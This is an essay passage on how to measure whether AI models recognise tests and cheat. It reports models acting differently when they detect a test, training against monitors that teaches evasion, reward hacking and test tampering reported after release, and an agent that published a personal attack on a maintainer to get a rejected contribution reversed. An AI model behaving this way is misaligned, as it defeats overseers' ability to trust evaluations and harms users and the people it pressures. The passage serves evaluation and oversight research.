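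A developer can instead check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. METR is exploring activation probes, small programs that use this activity to estimate what the model is representing, for instance that it is in a test. A model can quite easily leave this recognition out of a written answer. Keeping it out of the computation that produces the model's behaviour is probably harder, though nobody has shown that this is impossible.

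In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an automated investigator with access to the model's internals review each transcript, and a second model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

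These figures are relevant to the honeypot study because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, the internal measure rose only from 35% to 43%, while the effect of the added sentence rose from 4 percentage points to 27. The tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the share of transcripts that show awareness is a poor guide to how much awareness changes behaviour.

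cheema's main objection is that Anthropic reported how often awareness shaped a choice but gave little or no indication of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. A developer could measure this by suppressing the internal signals linked to testing and running the same tasks again. If cheating rose, the original score was too favourable. Suppressing the signals might also disturb other parts of the model, so the developer would need to suppress some unrelated signals as a comparison.

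Outsiders usually can't make these measurements on a model whose weights are secret, so they have to rely on the developer's report. If the developer trained the model to lower its awareness score, the model might learn to recognise tests in ways the measurements don't detect, just as training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid triggering it.

### Counting what happens after release

When a model cheats on real work after release, its users are left with the results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes from recent evidence that models also cheat outside tests.

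Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users described on public sites. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody can calculate a cheating rate from them because the number of jobs that went well is unknown. Reports about a model may double because twice as many people use it. The list also probably omits cheating that users didn't notice.

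A single incident can still show that a behaviour seen in simulations also occurs outside them, though not how often. Anthropic (2026) presented its simulated tests of models from six companies alongside one such incident. After a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to press for a reversal.

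Developers and large customers are better placed to estimate rates, because they also have records of the jobs that went well. By the same rule of thumb as before, detecting a fall in cheating from 1% of sessions to 0.5% takes nearly 4,800 sessions with each model. The sessions also have to be comparable. If users give the new model harder jobs, it may cheat more often overall even though it would cheat less on the old jobs.

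Observation after release comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it lets a developer back its claim with money. Suppose a developer promises customers $1,000 for every confirmed case of cheating, and the promise brings in $300,000 of extra business over 10,000 jobs. A developer whose model cheats in 1% of jobs pays out $100,000 and gains from the promise, while one whose model cheats in 5% pays out $500,000 and loses. This meets Hurd's condition, provided that customers find the cheating. If they find only half of it, the second developer pays out $250,000 and profits from a false promise.
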